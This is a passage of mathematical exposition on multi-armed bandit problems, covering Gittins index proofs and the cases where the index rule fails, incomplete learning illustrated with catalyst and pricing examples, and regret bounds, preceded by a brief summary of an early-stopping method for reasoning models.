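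On four sets of mathematics problems, with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, stopping early in this way used up to 26% less computation than a fixed length limit at the same accuracy. When the method could also choose the model size, its best accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher than that of the largest model alone, and it matched that model with up to 12% less computation. The formula assumes that the forecasts are right, but the add-on has to learn them, and its predictions are less reliable early in a chain of reasoning, when stopping could save the most computation. The method also needs training examples whose answers can be scored, and it was tested only on mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check.

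## Why choosing the highest index is optimal, and when it is not

Gittins and Jones showed that comparing each arm separately with a known option is enough to choose among any number of uncertain arms. In the form that Scully and Terenin give the result, a plan is optimal if and only if it always plays an arm with the highest current index. The theorem holds under four conditions:

- The arms are independent, so results from one arm carry no information about another.
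- The agent plays exactly one arm in each period.
- An arm does not change while the agent leaves it alone.
- Discounting is geometric, meaning that every further period of delay multiplies a payoff by the same γ.

*Multi-Armed Bandits and the Gittins Index* (Kleinberg, 2017) also assumes that there are finitely many arms and that payoffs stay within a fixed range. Most practical problems satisfy both assumptions.

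Niño-Mora points out in *Multi-armed restless bandits, index policies, and dynamic priority allocation* (2010) that the number of equations in ordinary dynamic programming grows exponentially with the number of arms. The theorem removes this growth. Suppose a chemist has five new catalysts and may test each up to 20 times. Each catalyst can have 231 different tallies of successes and failures, so the five together have about 658 billion combinations. With the theorem, she needs 231 indices per catalyst, or 231 in total if she starts with the same prior for every catalyst.

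Goldberg (2017), in *Multi-arm bandits*, describes a doctoral student who has a steady project that yields one result a day on average and a new problem of an unfamiliar type. From her past record, she thinks the new problem has a 1/2 chance of yielding one result every day, a 1/4 chance of yielding five results on one day in three and nothing otherwise, and a 1/4 chance of being hopeless. She should give up on it after eight days in a row without a result if her discount factor is 0.99 per day, and after three if it is 0.9. She should never return to it if the steady project is her only alternative, because that project's index never changes. If she has several uncertain problems, however, she may well return to one she dropped, since the indices of the others can fall below its index.

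The theorem implies that if an arm is the best choice from some set of arms, it is still the best choice after other arms are removed from the set. Kleinberg shows that this property is equivalent to the theorem and notes that nobody has found a direct proof of it. A quick way to show that no index can work for a problem is therefore to find a case where adding a third arm reverses the agent's choice between the first two.

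### Weber's proof

The index is also the fair charge for playing an arm in a casino, and Weber (1992) built a short proof on this idea in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*. Suppose the casino starts by charging the gambler the arm's index for each play. Whenever bad results push the index below the charge, the gambler would rather stop, so the casino lowers the charge to the new index, which is just enough to keep him playing. The casino never raises the charge, so this "prevailing charge" is the lowest index the arm has had so far.

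With a flat prior and γ = 0.9, the charge for the chemist's new catalyst would change as follows if the first four trials were a success, two failures and another success.

| Results so far | Index | Prevailing charge |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7029 | 0.7029 |
| success | 0.8001 | 0.7029 |
| success, failure | 0.6346 | 0.6346 |
| success, failure, failure | 0.5163 | 0.5163 |
| success, failure, failure, success | 0.6010 | 0.5163 |

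Now suppose the casino offers several arms, each with its own prevailing charge. Each time the gambler plays an arm, he pays its charge and collects its payoff.

However he plays, the gambler's expected payoffs are at most equal to his expected charges. While an arm's charge stays constant, it is a fair price for playing until the next reduction, so a gambler who plays until then breaks even. If he leaves earlier, when the index is above the charge, he gives up a game that has become favourable, and he loses on average. Kleinberg explains that pausing does not help either. A pause at the moment of a reduction multiplies all later payoffs and charges by the same power of γ, so a game that breaks even still does. A pause at any other time delays the profitable part of a stretch after the gambler has already played the unprofitable part. Playing other arms in the meantime can't help him time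 his return, because the arms are independent.

The next step is to find the order of play that earns the casino the most. Each arm's charges never rise, and they depend only on the results of that arm's own plays, not on when those plays happen. So the gambler can only decide how to interleave these sequences of charges. Earlier payments are discounted less, so the discounted total is highest when he pays the largest charges first, which he does by always playing the arm with the highest current charge.

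Kleinberg gives an example with three arms, whose charges are 5, 3, 3, 1, …; 4, 4, 4, 2, …; and 6, 3, 1, 1, …. Always playing the arm with the highest current charge gives 6, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2. Another order gives 5, 4, 6, 3, 4, 3, 3, 4, 2, 1, 2. At γ = 0.9, these eleven charges have a discounted total of 26.4 in the first order and 25.5 in the second.

An agent that always plays the arm with the highest index pays the charges in this sorted order. It also breaks even, because it leaves an arm only when the arm's charge has just fallen. Putting the steps together,

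payoffs of any plan ≤ charges paid under that plan ≤ charges paid under the index rule = payoffs of the index rule.

The casino and its charges are imaginary. They only provide an upper bound on what any plan can earn. The index rule reaches that bound, so no plan can earn more.

### Interchange and retirement

Gittins proved the theorem with an interchange argument, which shows that swapping two pieces of a plan improves it, and Weber lists more than twenty later proofs and reformulations. In Weber's example, a machine has two jobs. At γ = 0.9, one job takes two periods and then yields a reward of 10, and the other takes four periods and then yields 14. Doing the short job first is worth 8.10 + 7.44 = 15.54, and doing the long one first is worth 9.19 + 5.31 = 14.50. Swapping adjacent jobs shows that it is better to start with the job that has the higher value of rγ^t/(1−γ^t), where r is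 the reward and t the time needed. This value is the job's Gittins index divided by 1−γ. For uncertain arms, the pieces are runs of plays that end at the best stopping time. If a plan delays the arm with the highest index, moving that arm's run to the front can't lower the plan's value, because no other sequence of plays yields more reward per unit of discounted time. The interchange is difficult because the lengths of the runs are random, and Weber's proof avoids it.

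In his 1980 proof, Peter Whittle gave the agent the option of retiring at any time with a lump sum M. If M rises slightly, the agent's total expected value rises by that amount times the expected discount factor at retirement. An agent using the index rule plays each arm until its index drops below (1−γ)M and retires once every index is below that level, so its working time is the sum of the times it spends on the arms. Those times are independent, so the expected discount factor at retirement is the product of the expected discount factors for the arms. Whittle used this product to write down the value of the whole problem, then checked with dynamic programming that no other choice of arm does better.

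Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that an arm has a 1/2 chance of paying 1 on every trial, otherwise always pays nothing, and reveals which in one trial. Its index is 0.909, so the agent would retire at once for any retirement payment M above 9.09. For a lower M, the agent retires only after every arm has failed, so the expected discount factor at retirement is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 with one such arm and 0.45² = 0.2025 with two. At M = 0, two arms are worth 9.09 − 0.2025 × 9.09 = 7.25, which matches the direct calculation of 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 5. One arm alone is worth 5, so the second adds only 2.25. Weber's 1992 paper proved more generally that an arm never adds more value to a larger collection than to a smaller one contained in it.

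El Karoui and Karatzas (1993), in *General Gittins index processes in discrete time*, used some of Whittle's ideas to prove the theorem for arms whose future depends on their whole past, not only their current state.

Whittle recalled that the bandit problem so exhausted Allied scientists during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as an instrument of "intellectual sabotage". Kleinberg warns that changing any assumption of the Gittins index theorem gives a problem hard enough to serve the same purpose today.

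### Costs of switching between arms

A chemist who changes to a different process may have to clean the reactor, and a researcher who changes topics has to read new literature. Banks and Sundaram (1994) proved in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* that no index can guarantee an optimal choice when switching has such costs.

An example shows why an index rule can fail when changing processes costs money. Process A is running and pays 5 every week forever. Process B pays 7 in its first week and nothing afterwards. Each change of process costs 1.5, and γ = 0.9. Staying with A is worth 50. Changing to B for a week and then back to A is worth 7 − 1.5 − 1.35 + 45 = 49.15, so the chemist should stay. Now add process D, which pays 5.2 every week forever. Changing to D immediately is worth 52 − 1.5 = 50.5, but running B for a week first is worth 7 − 1.5 + 0.9 × 50.5 = 50.95. She should now choose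 B over A, even though neither process has changed. An index that depends only on a process's own state would have to be higher for A in the first case and higher for B in the second. Giving a bonus to the process already in use doesn't help, because A is in use in both cases.

In Weber's proof, the agent can merge the arms' charges in any order at no cost, but this is no longer true when switching arms is costly. Taking the charges from highest to lowest may require many switches, and the cost of each switch depends on which arm came before it.

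*A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* (Niño-Mora, 2008) builds on work by Asawa and Teneketzis, who gave each arm two indices. The continuation index, which is the ordinary Gittins index, applies to the arm in use, and the switching index applies to an arm the agent would have to change to. These indices still determine part of the optimal plan, but not all of it.

### Deadlines and changing impatience

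The pausing step in Weber's proof needs geometric discounting because it relies on a delay multiplying every later payoff and charge by the same factor. In their 1985 book *Bandit Problems*, Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt showed that the index rule can fail under other ways of weighting time.

A fixed deadline is the most common case in which choosing the highest index is not optimal. Suppose a researcher has two weeks left on a contract and counts both weeks equally. A long project pays 10 if she spends both weeks on it and nothing otherwise. A short project takes one week and pays 6. With only these two projects, she should start the long one. If a second short project that pays 5 becomes available, she should do the two short ones for a total of 11. The additional project reverses her choice between the first two, so no index can be right in both cases, even one that takes the time left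 into account.

With a deadline, the choice between one uncertain arm and a known option still has a threshold, but it depends on the number of periods left. Niño-Mora credits this result to a 1956 paper by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin. Without discounting, an arm with a flat prior is worth trying if the known option is worth up to 0.50 per period with one period left, 0.556 with two and 0.591 with three. The threshold falls as the deadline approaches, even if the agent never plays the arm. In *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Niño-Mora therefore treats a problem with a deadline as one in which unplayed arms change.

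With hyperbolic discounting, the difficulty is instead that the agent's own later choices can overturn a plan that is optimal today. Such an agent might give a payoff t weeks away a weight of 1/(1+t), so it is very impatient about next week but hardly distinguishes between week 50 and week 51. Suppose a trial costs 1 and brings in 1.8 one week later. Running it now is worth −1 + 1.8/2 = −0.1, while planning to run it next week is worth −1/2 + 1.8/3 = +0.1. The agent therefore plans to run it next week, but when next week comes, the value of running it immediately is again −0.1, and the agent puts it off. Under geometric discounting, a trial that is worth planning for next week is also worth running when the time comes.

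### Arms that change while the agent is elsewhere

If the agent can play two arms in every period, the sorted order may be impossible to carry out. Suppose two arms pay 6 once and then nothing, a third pays 5 twice and then nothing, and γ = 0.9. The two arms that pay 6 have the highest indices. Playing them together first leaves the third arm to be played alone in the next two periods, for a total of 12 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 20.55. Playing the third arm in each of the first two periods, alongside a different one of the other arms each time, gives 11 + 9.9 = 20.9. Every arm keeps its own sequence of charges, but the agent cannot play the third arm twice in one period.

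The theorem fails more seriously for restless bandits, whose arms can change while the agent is not playing them. Suppose arm A pays 2 only if the agent plays it this period, and arm B pays 3 the first time the agent plays it. Ranking the arms by what a single play pays puts B first and earns 3. Playing A first earns 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. In the casino, changing the order of play would now change the arms' charges.

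In 1988 Whittle proposed a substitute for the Gittins index when unplayed arms can also change. He required the agent to play a fixed number of arms only on average, not in every period. The problem then splits into one problem per arm, in which the agent receives a subsidy λ for every period it leaves the arm alone. The Whittle index of an arm in a given state is the subsidy at which the agent is indifferent between playing the arm and leaving it. If unplayed arms do not change, the Whittle index equals the Gittins index.

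The Whittle index exists only for indexable arms. An arm is indexable if, whenever the agent should leave it alone in some state at one subsidy, the agent should also leave it alone in that state at any higher subsidy. Some arms do not meet this condition, and *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) describes the question of which ones do as subtle and not yet fully understood. Even for indexable arms, the Whittle index rule is only an approximation. In the example with arms A and B, the Whittle indices are 2 and 3, so the rule also starts with B.

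Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan for restless arms is PSPACE-hard. Computer scientists do not expect any PSPACE-hard problem to have an exact method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

### Arms that carry information about each other

Of the theorem's conditions, research most obviously violates independence, because a result in one project often changes the prospects of others. Some weaker forms of independence are enough for the theorem to hold. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) proves it for arms that are independent only given certain information. But the index rule can be far from optimal if playing one arm tells the agent something new about another.

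Take an agent with γ = 0.99 and a known option that pays 0.6 per period. Method B has a probability of 0.1 of paying 1 in every period forever. Otherwise it costs the agent 10 in the first period, and the agent then abandons it. The index λ of method B solves

100λ = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−10 + 0.99 × 100λ),

which gives λ ≈ 0.09. There is also a test that takes one period, pays nothing and shows whether B works. As an arm, the test has an index of 0. The known option therefore has the highest index, and an agent that follows the index rule uses it forever, for a total of 60. The other plans are worth:

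- Trying B immediately: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−10 + 0.99 × 60) ≈ 54.5.
- Running the test first: 0.99 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60) ≈ 63.4.

The agent gives up 0.6 in payoff by running the test, but the test raises its total by 3.4. The index rule leaves out this gain because the test's entire value comes from what the agent learns about B.

In the casino, the test would be free and each play of B would cost 0.09. A gambler could run the test and play B only if the result was good, collecting 1 per period for that charge. His expected profit would be about 9. The proof's claim that no gambler can expect a profit requires the arms to be independent, and without independence the charges no longer limit what a plan can earn. Weber's result on additional arms also fails, because adding B or the test alone to the known option gains nothing, but adding both gains 3.4.

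More patience does not solve the problem. The test is worth running once the agent's effective horizon exceeds 16 periods, but an agent following the index rule ignores B until its horizon exceeds about 239 periods, and then tries B without testing. Trying B without testing loses 9.54 on average compared with knowing the answer from the start, while running the test loses 0.64. At γ = 0.99, B is worth trying directly if its chance of success is above 21%, but worth testing if the chance is above 1.5%.

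A simple remedy in this example is to treat the test and method B as one arm whose first play is the test. The combined arm's index is 0.91, well above 0.6, so an agent using the index rule will run the test. This works because testing first is better than using B untested, whatever the agent's other options are.

The best way to use an arm can also depend on the alternatives. Scully and Terenin discuss a version of the closed-box problem in which the agent may take a box without opening it. In their example, a box costs 1 to open and contains 14 with probability 1/2 and is otherwise empty. If the agent's best alternative is worth less than 2, it should take the box unopened. If the alternative is worth between 2 and 12, it should open the box and then choose. Above 12, it should leave the box alone. A single number for each box does not capture this dependence on the other boxes. Fu and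 colleagues proved that finding the best plan for such problems is NP-hard, so a method that solves large cases both exactly and quickly is very unlikely to exist.

Basic research is like a test of many methods at once. Suppose that one period of research, which yields no reward itself, shows which of several methods work. Each method independently has the same prospects as B.

| Methods the research informs about | Index of each method | Index of the research | Value of using the known option forever | Value of doing the research first |
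|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 60 | 63.4 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0 | 60 | 75.6 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0 | 60 | 85.2 |

The research becomes much more valuable as it applies to more methods, but the indices stay the same. A funder who ranked projects by their own expected returns would reject the research in every row, even if the ranking fully counted what each project reveals about itself. A funder who combined the research with one of the methods would count only the benefit to that method. To value the research correctly, the funder has to consider all the projects that might use the results.

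The example makes the research look better than it often is, because the answer is certain and takes only one period. With a single method, the research would be worth doing only if it took six periods or fewer. With ten methods, it could take up to 35 periods and still be worth doing, and the delay would matter less than the accuracy of the funder's guesses about the methods.

### How well index rules do outside the theorem

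Index rules often do well when the theorem does not apply, as they did in Gutin and Farias's simulations, which counted every period equally.

For restless bandits, Niño-Mora reported in 2010 that a growing number of experiments, in areas including wireless transmission, target tracking and the routing of unmanned aircraft, had found Whittle's rule to be nearly optimal. It also did better than earlier rules designed for particular problems. Weber and Weiss proved that, under certain conditions, the rule's shortfall from the optimum per arm shrinks to zero as the number of arms and the number the agent can play grow in proportion. Their result applies to long-run average payoff, not discounted payoff, and is little guide to problems with two or three arms, such as the one above, where the rule earns 3 instead of 4.7. Niño-Mora described theoretical bounds on the shortfall as an open problem.

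The closed-box problem with optional opening has firmer guarantees. Scully and Terenin report that the best plan has two phases, and that the agent follows the index rule in the second. The hard part is deciding when to switch phases. Researchers have used this structure to design methods that come as close to the optimum as the user wants, in time polynomial in the number of boxes.

For correlated arms, the best evidence comes from Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the highest point of an unknown function that takes substantial resources to evaluate, such as the performance of a machine learning model under different settings. Every possible input is a box, and opening one also gives information about similar inputs. As Scully and Terenin point out, the index rule updates the index of every input after each evaluation, but calculates each index as though the next evaluation would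 reveal nothing about the other inputs. In a comparison on three test problems, with 16 random starts each, the index rule or a minor variant did best on two and was competitive on the third.

This success is consistent with the example of the informative test. In Bayesian optimisation, any input might turn out to be the best one, so the agent has a reason to evaluate it even if it ignores what the result reveals about other inputs. The test of method B can never be the best option, so an agent that ignores what it reveals about other options has no reason to run it. The index rule is therefore least reliable for actions that produce only information.

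Changing the objective can sometimes make a problem solvable with an index again. Operators of computer systems often care more about avoiding very long waits than about the average wait. Always serving the job with the least work remaining minimises the average wait, but it can leave long jobs waiting for a very long time. A job that becomes more urgent while it waits looks like a restless arm, and ordinary discounting adds to the problem by giving a late job less weight the longer it waits. Yu and Scully replaced the discount factor with a factor slightly above 1, so that the penalty for a late job grows with every period. In simulations with 50 million job arrivals, the resulting index rule reduced the frequency of long waits more than other recent rules did.

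For restless bandits, a user can also check how well an index rule performs on a particular problem without knowing the best plan. Whittle's relaxed problem requires the agent to respect the limit on plays only on average, so it allows every plan that the real problem allows. The best payoff in the relaxed problem is therefore at least as high as the best payoff in the real one. If the index rule's simulated payoff comes close to this upper bound, the rule is close to optimal for that problem.

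## How a discounting agent can settle on the worse option

An agent that always plays the arm with the highest Gittins index maximises its expected discounted payoff, but it may still settle permanently on an inferior arm. An arm's index stays fixed while the agent isn't playing it, because the agent learns nothing new about it. If the agent switches to an option whose payoffs are already known, that option's index stays fixed too, so the agent never switches back. Permanently abandoning the option that is in fact best is called incomplete learning.

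An agent can settle permanently on the worse arm only by underestimating the better one, because it then stops playing the better arm and never sees the results that would correct its estimate. If it overestimates an arm, it keeps playing it, and the results correct the estimate.

### How often a good catalyst gets lost

Suppose the chemist's usual catalyst is worth 0.6 per use and her new one works 80% of the time, but she does not know the new one's success rate. She has a flat prior on that rate and γ = 0.9, so she tries the new catalyst.

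With the index table for γ = 0.9, she permanently abandons the better catalyst if its first trial fails, which has a probability of 0.2, or if a success is followed by two failures, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. These two cases have a combined probability of 23.2%. Longer unlucky sequences, such as two successes and three failures, raise the total to about 28%.

A chemist with γ = 0.99 gives up less easily. After one failure the index is still about 0.70, and she tries again. If the second trial also fails, the index falls to about 0.57 and she gives up, but this happens only 4% of the time. After a success and two failures the index is about 0.67, and she stops only after a third failure. Overall, she abandons the catalyst in 6% to 7% of cases.

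| True success rate of the new catalyst | Chance of losing it at γ = 0.9 | Chance of losing it at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 6–7% |
| 0.7 | over 50% | over 20% |

Both chemists are most likely to miss a catalyst that is only slightly better than the usual one, where the loss is also smallest. The loss is 0.1 per week if the missed catalyst has a success rate of 0.7, and 0.3 per week if its rate is 0.9.

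### The effect of the prior

The chance that the chemist gives up on the same new catalyst can be close to 0 or exactly 1, depending on what the chemist believed at the start. Throughout the table, γ is 0.9, the usual catalyst's success rate is 0.6 and the new catalyst's true success rate is 0.8.

| Prior | Expected payoff | Index before any trial | Chance of losing the catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
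| Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.8452 | about 5% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.7029 | about 28% |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.6346 | about 32% |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 0.5001 | 100% |

From Beta(3, 1), the chemist keeps going even if the first two trials fail, because the index is then 0.6010. Her optimism hurts her when the new catalyst is poor, because she always runs at least three trials of it. From Beta(1, 2), she never runs a trial.

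The two middle priors have the same mean, but Beta(2, 2) carries twice as much weight. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) proves, for a wide family of payoff distributions, that an arm with a given expected payoff is more attractive the less the agent knows about it. The chemist with the Beta(2, 2) prior therefore starts closer to giving up.

A very pessimistic prior can stop even a patient agent from exploring. The chemist who starts at Beta(1, 9), because she has seen many suggested catalysts fail, thinks there is only about one chance in 4,000 that this one has a success rate above 0.6. Even if a single trial would reveal the exact rate, she should not run it unless her effective horizon is longer than about 47,000 weeks, or 900 years. Skipping the trial loses her very little if her prior is right, but if she has generalised from the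 wrong catalysts, she will never find out because she never tests this one.

### A shop that settles on the wrong price

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shop that does not know how many customers will buy at each price. The shop chooses from a finite set of prices and discounts future revenue. Each price is an arm, each customer is one play, and the payoff is the price if the customer buys and nothing otherwise. Rothschild showed that a shop that prices optimally may never learn the demand for its goods.

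Suppose a shop can charge either 10 or 6 for an item that costs it nothing, and knows that every customer will buy at 6. This is the chemist's problem with the payoffs multiplied by ten. If 80% of customers would pay 10, the higher price earns an average of 8 per customer, but with a flat prior and γ = 0.9 per customer, about 28% of such shops settle on 6. Shops with the same costs and customers would keep charging different prices, and none would see a reason to change.

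If the shop knows nothing about demand at either price, it gives up on the better one less easily. With flat priors, the index is 7.03 for the price of 10 and 4.22 for the price of 6, so the shop starts at 10. One refusal lowers that index to 5.00, still the higher of the two. A second lowers it to 3.80, and the shop switches to 6. If almost everyone buys at 6, it never tries 10 again. The probability of two refusals at the start is only 4%, compared with 20% for the single refusal that is enough to make the shop switch when a sale at 6 is certain. The shop switches sooner in that case because its alternative is better.

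Treating prices as independent arms ignores the fact that anyone who would pay 10 would also pay 6. The economist Andrew McLennan accounted for this in 1984 by giving the seller a continuous range of prices and two possible demand curves. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi studied the same kind of model in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010) and gave an example in which the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, the probability of a sale is 0.5 under both, so sales at that price don't help the seller tell which curve is right.

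A seller who gives the second curve a probability of 2/3 maximizes her expected revenue from the next customer by charging exactly 1. The result doesn't change her belief, so she charges 1 again. She earns 0.50 per customer, when the best price would earn 0.54 or 0.53, depending on the curve. Unlike the chemist, she keeps using her chosen option and collecting data, but the data don't help her determine which curve is true.

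Harrison and colleagues showed that a seller who always maximises immediate revenue can drift towards this price from other starting beliefs. McLennan proved that, for some pairs of demand curves, a seller who plans ahead optimally but discounts can also drift towards it. The example shows why planning ahead may not help. Charging 1.1 for one customer would cost the seller 0.005 in expected revenue and move her belief only to 0.70 or 0.64. The better prices she could set afterwards would bring in about 0.00013 more per customer. If she made no other use of the result, the test would pay for itself only at a γ above about 0.975. According to Harrison and colleagues, a seller who always charges prices at which the two curves differ by at least a fixed amount finds the right curve exponentially fast.

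### How general the result is

In a wide range of problems, though not all, it can be optimal to stop short of learning everything. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved under general conditions that the beliefs of an agent with an infinite, discounted future eventually converge, though not necessarily to the truth. Learning is complete in some problems. If a catalyst either always works or never does, for example, one trial shows which, so a chemist who runs it can't reject a good catalyst because of bad luck.

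Banks and Sundaram (1992) gave a stronger result for bandit problems in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*. They assumed independent arms, geometric discounting, an infinite horizon and a finite number of arm types, where an arm's type fixes how its payoffs are distributed. Under these conditions, whenever an optimal agent chooses an arm, there is a positive probability that the same arm will remain an optimal choice forever, even if the agent has an endless supply of untried arms. A worker who can always apply to another employer may therefore stay with the first one for life, without ever learning what the others are like.

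One might expect better arms to be more likely to survive. Banks and Sundaram showed that they are if a higher payoff is always stronger evidence for a better type (the monotone likelihood ratio property), but that otherwise the order can reverse. Take an agent with γ = 0.9, a known option that pays 1, and an arm that is equally likely to be one of three types:

- a good type, which pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3;
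- a middling type, which always pays 1.5;
- a worthless type, which always pays nothing.

The agent can identify a middling arm, the second-best type, on the first play, and then plays it forever. A good arm, the best type, usually gives no reward at first, so it looks like a worthless one. The optimal agent abandons an arm that starts with six zeros in a row, which happens with 12% of good arms.

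Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the conclusion of Rothschild and of Banks and Sundaram to more general payoffs and priors. "Endogenous" means that the agent's own choices determine which data it gets. The result holds so widely because an agent that played two arms forever would learn the average payoff of both, and both exploration premiums would shrink to zero. It would then stop playing the worse one. So unless two arms are equally good, the agent ends up playing only one. An early run of bad results can push the best arm's index below another arm's, and if that other arm then does reasonably well, its index may never fall far enough for the agent to return to the best one.

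As γ approaches 1, the chance of such a loss shrinks but does not reach zero. With a flat prior and a usual catalyst worth 0.6, a chemist with γ = 0.999 gives up on the new catalyst after at most five failures in a row. With γ = 0.999999, an effective horizon of a million weeks, she gives up after at most eleven. These limits come from supposing that one more trial would reveal the exact success rate, and finding that even such a trial would not be worth a week without the usual catalyst. Each further failure she accepts requires a horizon at least 2.5 times as long, so the number she accepts grows only with the logarithm of her horizon. A loss still becomes very unlikely, because a catalyst with a true rate of 0.8 begins with eleven failures only about twice in 100 million attempts.

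This result depends on discounting. An agent that counted every week of an endless future equally would lose more by using the worse arm forever than by any finite amount of further testing.

### Whether the agent is making a mistake

The chemist who drops the new catalyst after one failure makes no mistake by her own standards. Her posterior, Beta(1, 2), still gives a 16% probability that the new catalyst is better than her usual one, but she stops because she expects to lose more by testing it again than she would gain from the result. Suppose the next trial would reveal the exact success rate. Running it would lower her expected payoff that week by 0.6 − 0.333 = 0.267. Being able to switch to a better catalyst is worth 0.021 per week on average, and at γ = 0.9 all the later weeks together have a weight of 9, so the expected gain is only 0.192. A real trial would tell her much less, so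 she would gain even less from it.

Her estimate isn't biased either if her prior is right, because the catalysts that fail their first trial have an average success rate of one third. This particular catalyst works 80% of the time, so her estimate of it is permanently too low, but she could not have distinguished it from the others that failed.

Among the good options that agents abandon, their estimates are consistently too low. An arm's index is never lower than its expected payoff, so the chemist drops the new catalyst only when she expects less than 0.6 from it. If its true rate is above 0.6, she must be underestimating it at that moment.

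*Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) bases a theory of human biases on this pattern. A walker returning to camp sees the grass moving and can either cross it, at the risk of a snake bite, or take a long detour. Only crossing gives information about how common snakes are. De Lara showed that a walker who maximises expected discounted payoff may cross for a while, stops only right after a bite, and then takes the detour forever. If bites are in fact rare, the walker by then overestimates the risk. De Lara suggests that natural selection may have favoured people who behave this way. The model shows that such behaviour can be optimal, but not that human caution arose from it.

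The more serious objection is to the discount factor. If the catalyst's true rate is 0.8, dropping it loses 0.2 of a batch every week. With γ = 0.9, the chemist counts all the later losses together as 1.8 batches. Her employer, if it cares equally about each of the next 1,000 weeks, counts them as 200, so it would want her to keep testing for much longer, even if the two agreed on every probability. A rival laboratory's results could also revive her interest in the catalyst, but in the standard bandit problem an agent learns about an arm only by playing it.

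Researchers have built different theories around these two attitudes. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) describes a school descended from Robbins that puts complete learning first and uses lost payoff only to compare rules that are certain to find the best arm. For the school descended from Gittins, finding the best arm has no value of its own, and the discount factor determines how much payoff the agent should give up to look for it.

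## Regret and what very patient agents do

An agent that counts every week of an endless future equally cannot rank its plans by total payoff, because almost every plan has an infinite total. Researchers in the tradition of Robbins compare losses instead. Regret is the payoff an agent loses over T plays compared with always choosing the truly best arm. If an arm's expected payoff is Δ below the best arm's, each play of it adds Δ to the regret, so

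regret after T plays = sum over all arms of Δ × (expected number of plays of that arm).

Suppose one catalyst works 50% of the time and another 60%. A chemist who picks one at random every week loses 0.05 of a batch per week on average, or 500 batches over 10,000 weeks. Regret depends on the actual success rates, not on the agent's prior, so a rule with low regret has to do well whatever the rates turn out to be.

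### Where the logarithm comes from

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give the proof for arms that either succeed or fail. The limit applies to every rule that, whatever the success rates, plays inferior arms only rarely in the long run. This condition is needed because a rule that always plays the first arm has no regret when that arm is the best.

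If an arm has success rate p and the best arm has success rate q, such a rule must in the long run play the inferior arm at least about ln T / kl(p, q) times, where

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence an average trial gives that the arm's success rate is p rather than q.

For the two catalysts, kl(0.5, 0.6) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204, so the chemist must try the worse catalyst about 49 ln T times. That is about 450 times in 10,000 plays, or 680 times in a million. The regret is a tenth of that, about 45 or 68.

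The logarithm comes from the need to rule out a second world, in which the catalyst that seems worse really works slightly more than 60% of the time. Even in that world, bad luck can make its success rate look like 50%. Each extra trial makes such bad luck less likely by a roughly constant factor, so its probability after m trials is about e^(−m × kl). If it happens and the chemist stops testing after m trials, she uses the wrong catalyst for the rest of the T weeks. That loss grows in proportion to T, so she can keep the expected loss under control only if the probability of being misled falls to about 1/T, which takes m = ln T / kl trials. Each tenfold increase in T requires only about 113 more trials of the worse catalyst.

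The next table applies the formula to a million plays when the worse arm succeeds half the time.

| Success rate of the better arm | Plays of the worse arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 680 | 68 |
| 0.51 | 69,000 | 690 |

Arms that are hard to tell apart cause more regret, even though each mistake is smaller. But the formula is accurate only for large T. With 100 plays, it gives 226 trials of the 50% catalyst. With a million plays and success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, it gives nearly seven million trials of the worse arm, although an agent that always chose that arm would lose only an expected 1,000 successes.

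### The hardest problem for a given number of plays

Mistakes lose little when the differences between arms are very small, and very large differences are easy to detect. The worst case lies in between, at a difference of about √(K/T) for K arms and T plays. Some arm gets at most T/K plays, and the average of that many results fluctuates by about √(K/T), so the agent can't reliably tell whether that arm is the best. If it is, the agent loses about √(K/T) on most of its T plays, for a total regret of order √(KT).

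Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that every rule has a regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some problem with K arms and T plays. For ten arms and 10,000 plays this is about 16. The regret of a rule called MOSS is never more than a constant multiple of √(KT), so the lower bound is within a constant factor of the best possible. Quadrupling the number of plays doubles the worst-case regret and halves the average loss per play.

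The worst-case bound is compatible with the logarithmic Lai–Robbins bound because it uses a different, harder problem for each T, whereas the Lai–Robbins bound applies to success rates that stay the same as T grows.

An agent can achieve nearly the same worst-case regret even if the arms' payoffs change over time. If the agent's rule involves no randomness, an opponent who knows the rule and sets the payoffs can make the agent's regret over T plays at least T/2, measured against the best single arm. A randomised rule called Exp3 chooses arms with better estimated records more often. With K arms, its expected regret against any fixed arm is at most √(2KT ln K), or about 680 for ten arms and 10,000 plays.

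### Upper confidence bounds

The standard way to get low regret is to always play the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the highest payoff that is still plausible given the arm's results. This rule is optimistic, but the agent either earns a high payoff because the arm is as good as its bound, or gets new results that lower the bound.

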